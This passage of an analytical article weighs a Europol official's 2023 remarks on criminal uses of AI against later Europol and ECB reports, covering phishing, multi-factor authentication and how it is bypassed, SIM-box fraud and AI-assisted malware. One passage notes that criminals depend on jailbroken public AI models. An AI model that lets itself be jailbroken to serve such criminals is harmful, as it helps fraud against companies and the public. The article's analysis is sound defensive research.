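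By contrast, the summary of his July 2023 appearance on the Future of Cyber Risk podcast lists legacy systems (old technology still in use), ransomware and AI among the major risks to organisations, with legacy systems one of the biggest. According to the summary, security teams need to watch for "1000-day" vulnerabilities as well as "zero-day" ones. Attackers can exploit a zero-day vulnerability before a fix exists, while a 1000-day vulnerability is presumably one that a company has left open for years.

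The summary includes impersonating CEOs among the criminal uses of AI, which goes back at least to the alleged voice cloning of 2019. But it also includes writing better code and more convincing spam, which are obvious uses of a large language model.

The difference between the two podcasts proves little, since an interviewer in mid-2023 had a reason to ask about AI that Carson did not have in September 2022. The change from Amann's 2019 remarks is a little clearer. A newspaper paraphrased him then as saying it was hard to predict whether attacks using AI would soon increase. By July 2023, if the summary is accurate, he thought criminals had started using AI.

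### The interview with Nordea

The interview with Sonebäck is undated, but the second half of 2023 or 2024 fits best. Amann mentioned "dedicated reports", and if Europol's report on ChatGPT, published on 27 March 2023, was one of them, the interview is later than that. When asked about his current role, he named only his Europol job, as his most recent one, and didn't mention the post at Austrian Post that he held by early 2025. He could still have given the interview before the July 2023 podcast episode came out.

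Sonebäck asked for the most significant or obvious threats to companies. Amann began with ransomware, which he called a "top threat" that went far beyond financial damage because gangs had attacked critical services such as healthcare. He then listed business email compromise and CEO fraud, followed by other fraud, phishing and supply-chain attacks. He got to AI only after also naming DDoS attacks (flooding a website or network with traffic), social engineering (manipulating people) and cryptojacking (using someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency).

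This order isn't necessarily a ranking. Ransomware is the only item he explicitly put at the top, and he introduced AI with the words "more recently", so he may have left it until last because it was new. But he also didn't mention AI when Sonebäck asked what was driving the growth of cybercrime. He said that more and more of life is connected to the internet, and that criminals can buy the tools and services they need. He seems to have seen AI as a way to make existing crimes more efficient.

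He also spoke of some threats as current and others as possible. He said that with AI-as-a-service "we also see a higher level of automation of attacks" and more use of deepfakes and disinformation. He said large language models "highlight new cybercrime risks", and gave the automated development of malware as an example.

| Claim | Source | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks are more automated | Nordea interview | Already happening |
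| Attackers use deepfakes and disinformation more | Nordea interview | Already happening |
| Language models could automate malware development | Nordea interview | A risk |
| Criminals use AI to impersonate CEOs, write better code and create more convincing spam | Podcast summary | Beginning to happen |

He gave no figures or cases in the interview to support any of his claims. He also did not mention phishing messages written by chatbots, so the podcast summary is the only source for his view on those.

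### Europol's report on ChatGPT

Europol (2023) gives some idea of what the remark about malware may have been based on. The agency's Innovation Lab held workshops on how criminals could abuse large language models and how the models could help investigators, according to MIA's *Europol issues warning on criminal use of ChatGPT* (2023). The main concerns were fraud and social engineering, disinformation, and cybercrime. The workshops used ChatGPT because it was the best-known and most widely used model available to the public. Europol also wrote a longer version of the report for police only.

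Europol acknowledged that everything ChatGPT provided was already on the internet. Its central argument was that a criminal who could ask follow-up questions and get specific steps would find it "significantly easier" to understand and commit crimes, as quoted in IAPP's *Europol report warns against criminal uses of generative AI* (2023). The Austrian interior ministry's magazine, Öffentliche Sicherheit, highlighted ChatGPT's ability to copy the style of a particular person or group, which would help a fraudster gain a victim's trust, and to write code for criminals with little technical knowledge.

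The workshops tested what a model would do when someone gave it a criminal task. They could not show how many criminals were doing so, and Amann's word "risks" reflects that limit better than much of the later commentary on AI and crime. Later forum research by Hughes and colleagues found little support for the idea that a chatbot would turn beginners into capable criminals.

The Council of the EU circulated Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) to national delegations in May 2023. The cover note lists Europol as the sender and names no individual, so it doesn't show whether Amann contributed to the report.

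### Why he recommended multi-factor authentication

Sonebäck also asked what one thing a typical large company should do. Amann replied that no single measure gives complete protection, then suggested starting with strong multi-factor authentication. This requires users to prove who they are in at least two ways, for example with a password and either a code from an app or a physical security key.

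Suppose a phishing email tricks an employee into typing her password into a fake login page. If her company relies on passwords alone, the criminal can open her mailbox, read her correspondence with suppliers, and send an invoice with new bank details from her real address. If the company also requires a code, the password isn't enough. The same check can stop a ransomware gang that has bought a stolen password for the company's remote-access system. Because it gives some protection against both ransomware and business email compromise, it is a sensible answer to a question about only one measure.

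Authentication does little to protect an employee who believes a false story, because it confirms who is making a payment but not whether the reason for it is true. The victims of the 2019 fraud and the Arup video call made the payments themselves. If a bank had asked for a second code, either of them would have entered the right one. Authentication also can't stop a fraudster who writes from a lookalike address, because he never logs in to the company's systems.

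Criminals can also get around the second check. Specialised dark web marketplaces offer tools for bypassing one-time passwords, according to Europol's 2026 IOCTA, *The evolving threat landscape*. One common trick is a fake login page that collects both the password and the code, then passes them to the real site before the code expires. Physical security keys resist this because they check which site is requesting the login. Amann may have had such differences in mind when he said "strong", but he didn't elaborate.

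Europol believes that phishing by email and text message is so prominent because criminals have adapted to the EU's move to two-factor authentication. This can't be the whole explanation, since phishing was common long before. But if a company protects its logins well, criminals have more reason to deceive its staff, and a fluent message or a familiar voice helps them most there. The measure Amann recommended therefore doesn't address much of the fraud in which AI is most useful. Against that fraud, companies need payment rules, such as approval by a second person who has had no contact with whoever is asking for the money.

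### Statements from Austrian Post and the central bank

There is much less on record from Amann about AI from the two jobs he has held since Europol. IDSF's *Speaker Profile*, which dates from his time at Austrian Post, doesn't mention AI.

SoSafe's 2025 report quotes Amann only on cooperation, and its quotations on AI come from other people. Frank Schätzing, a science-fiction author, recommends using AI to prepare for possible scenarios. Yasemine Douadi, who runs a cybersecurity media company, warns that calling someone to check a suspicious email may no longer help, because the voice may not be real. She is right to distrust a familiar voice on an incoming call, but calling back on a known number is still a good check, because a fraudster would have to intercept the call as well as clone the voice.

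The report's survey figures aren't Amann's either. SoSafe found that 91% of respondents expected AI-based attacks to become more of a threat over the next three years, and that 96% thought it important to detect such attacks, but only 26% rated their own ability to do so as high. The respondents were a little over 100 of SoSafe's own customers, so the figures measure the worries of people who already buy security training, not how many attacks used AI. The German edition of the report gives the share who consider detection important as 96% in the summary but 91% in the chapter on AI.

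In a separate survey of 500 security professionals in nine countries, about half chose the difficulty of tracing attacks as a main concern about AI, while 42% chose the realism of AI-generated content and 38% the scale and speed of automated attacks. The concern about tracing resembles Amann's 2019 remark about bots, but there is no sign that he was involved in the survey.

No statement on AI by Amann as head of the ECB's Digital Security Division has come to light, though he may well have discussed it at a conference or inside the bank. The bank itself has published a lot on the subject. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić writes that rising cyber threats and dependence on a few outside providers are adding to operational risk. The same issue contains *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), by Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus, Guido Pistorius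 and Jonas Wendelborn. Amann didn't co-write it, but it and Europol's 2026 report can help test what he said in 2023.

### AI in phishing and fraud

Europol now agrees with the podcast summary on phishing and goes further. It reports that generative AI lets criminal networks outside the EU tailor their stories to EU citizens and reach them quickly. The networks pose as bank helpdesks or police officers, and their business email compromise and CEO fraud have become more realistic.

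Europol has access to what police forces across the EU are seeing, so its view deserves some weight. But its chapter on fraud contains no count of AI-written messages, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce a good one, because a fluent email could come from a chatbot or from a criminal who writes well. Europol also uses the threat to argue that police need more AI tools, longer data retention and better access to the data held by online companies. These requests may be reasonable, but they give it a reason to stress how quickly criminals are advancing.

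The chapter's best-documented case of large-scale phishing involved SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone SIM cards and can send huge numbers of calls and texts while hiding where they come from. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who had been renting out at least 1,200 of these boxes, with 40,000 SIM cards registered to people from more than 80 countries. Criminals had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts, and most of the frauds it supported involved phishing for access to victims' email and bank accounts. Even if a chatbot writes the messages, people still have to carry SIM cards across borders and plug them in. Europol considers more sophisticated telecommunications equipment the main change in how fraudsters operate, ahead of technology that makes it easier to start committing fraud.

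Amann's claim about automation has the most specific support. Europol reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice chatbots to screen large numbers of potential victims before a human operator takes over, and use AI to write the operators' scripts. This is close to the automated scam conversations that Amann and his co-authors predicted in 2020, although people still do the final persuading.

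Europol expects a much greater effect from AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. It warns that they will raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels", but elsewhere in the same chapter calls them a driver of crime that is still developing. Amann did not make this forecast in his 2023 remarks, and those remarks do not depend on it.

### AI in malware and hacking

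Amann made two claims about code, and the evidence does not support them equally. One, from the podcast summary, is that criminals use AI to write better code, and it has held up reasonably well. Europol lists coding assistance among the uses of AI in fraud, and Hughes and colleagues found that AI saved skilled forum users time, which is consistent with the claim.

The "automated development of malware" that Amann mentioned to Sonebäck is a bigger step, because it suggests that software writes most of the code. The closest examples are the few malware programs Ciancaglini and Sancho list that get code from AI models. Europol describes how criminals can feed a model malware samples and guides to fraud to improve its output. It also reports that groups renting out ransomware are adding AI functions to attract affiliates, the people who carry out attacks with it. These functions could be anything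 from coding to negotiating with victims, so they don't show that AI is writing the malware. Europol adds, citing industry intelligence, that criminals often depend on jailbroken public models, whose providers can cut off their access.

AI's capabilities have changed far more since 2023 than the criminal uses of AI that police have documented. The ECB's analysts concluded that cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). They noted that Anthropic's Mythos, a model released to a restricted group in April 2026, had shown advanced hacking abilities earlier than experts expected. Within four months, Chinese models matched it on the simpler cybersecurity tests, though only the most advanced models could manage the harder ones. Many of the Chinese models cost much less and can be downloaded and modified,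 so there may be no company able to cut off a criminal's access.

The analysts also thought attackers might benefit first, which could put defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term. They explained that a bank has to pay for the best models, follow rules about how it uses them, and get decisions through a regulated organisation, while an attacker can use whatever is cheap and good enough.

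These comparisons make automated attacks more plausible than they were when Amann spoke, but they measure models' abilities, and the ECB's data on actual attacks don't show whether criminals are using the models. The database covers publicly reported attacks that had a political dimension or hit critical infrastructure, and it leaves out many financially motivated ransomware attacks, which were at the top of Amann's list. Its compilers also broadened their rules for including attacks on 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, so the increase in the totals after the release comes partly from the new rules.

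If cheap models are already good at simple tasks, companies with old, unpatched systems are most at risk. Exploiting a flaw that has been public for years usually takes less skill than finding a new one, so a cheap agent could plausibly do it across thousands of targets. The Future of Cyber Risk podcast summary lists legacy systems and AI as separate risks, but for these companies they may be the same risk.
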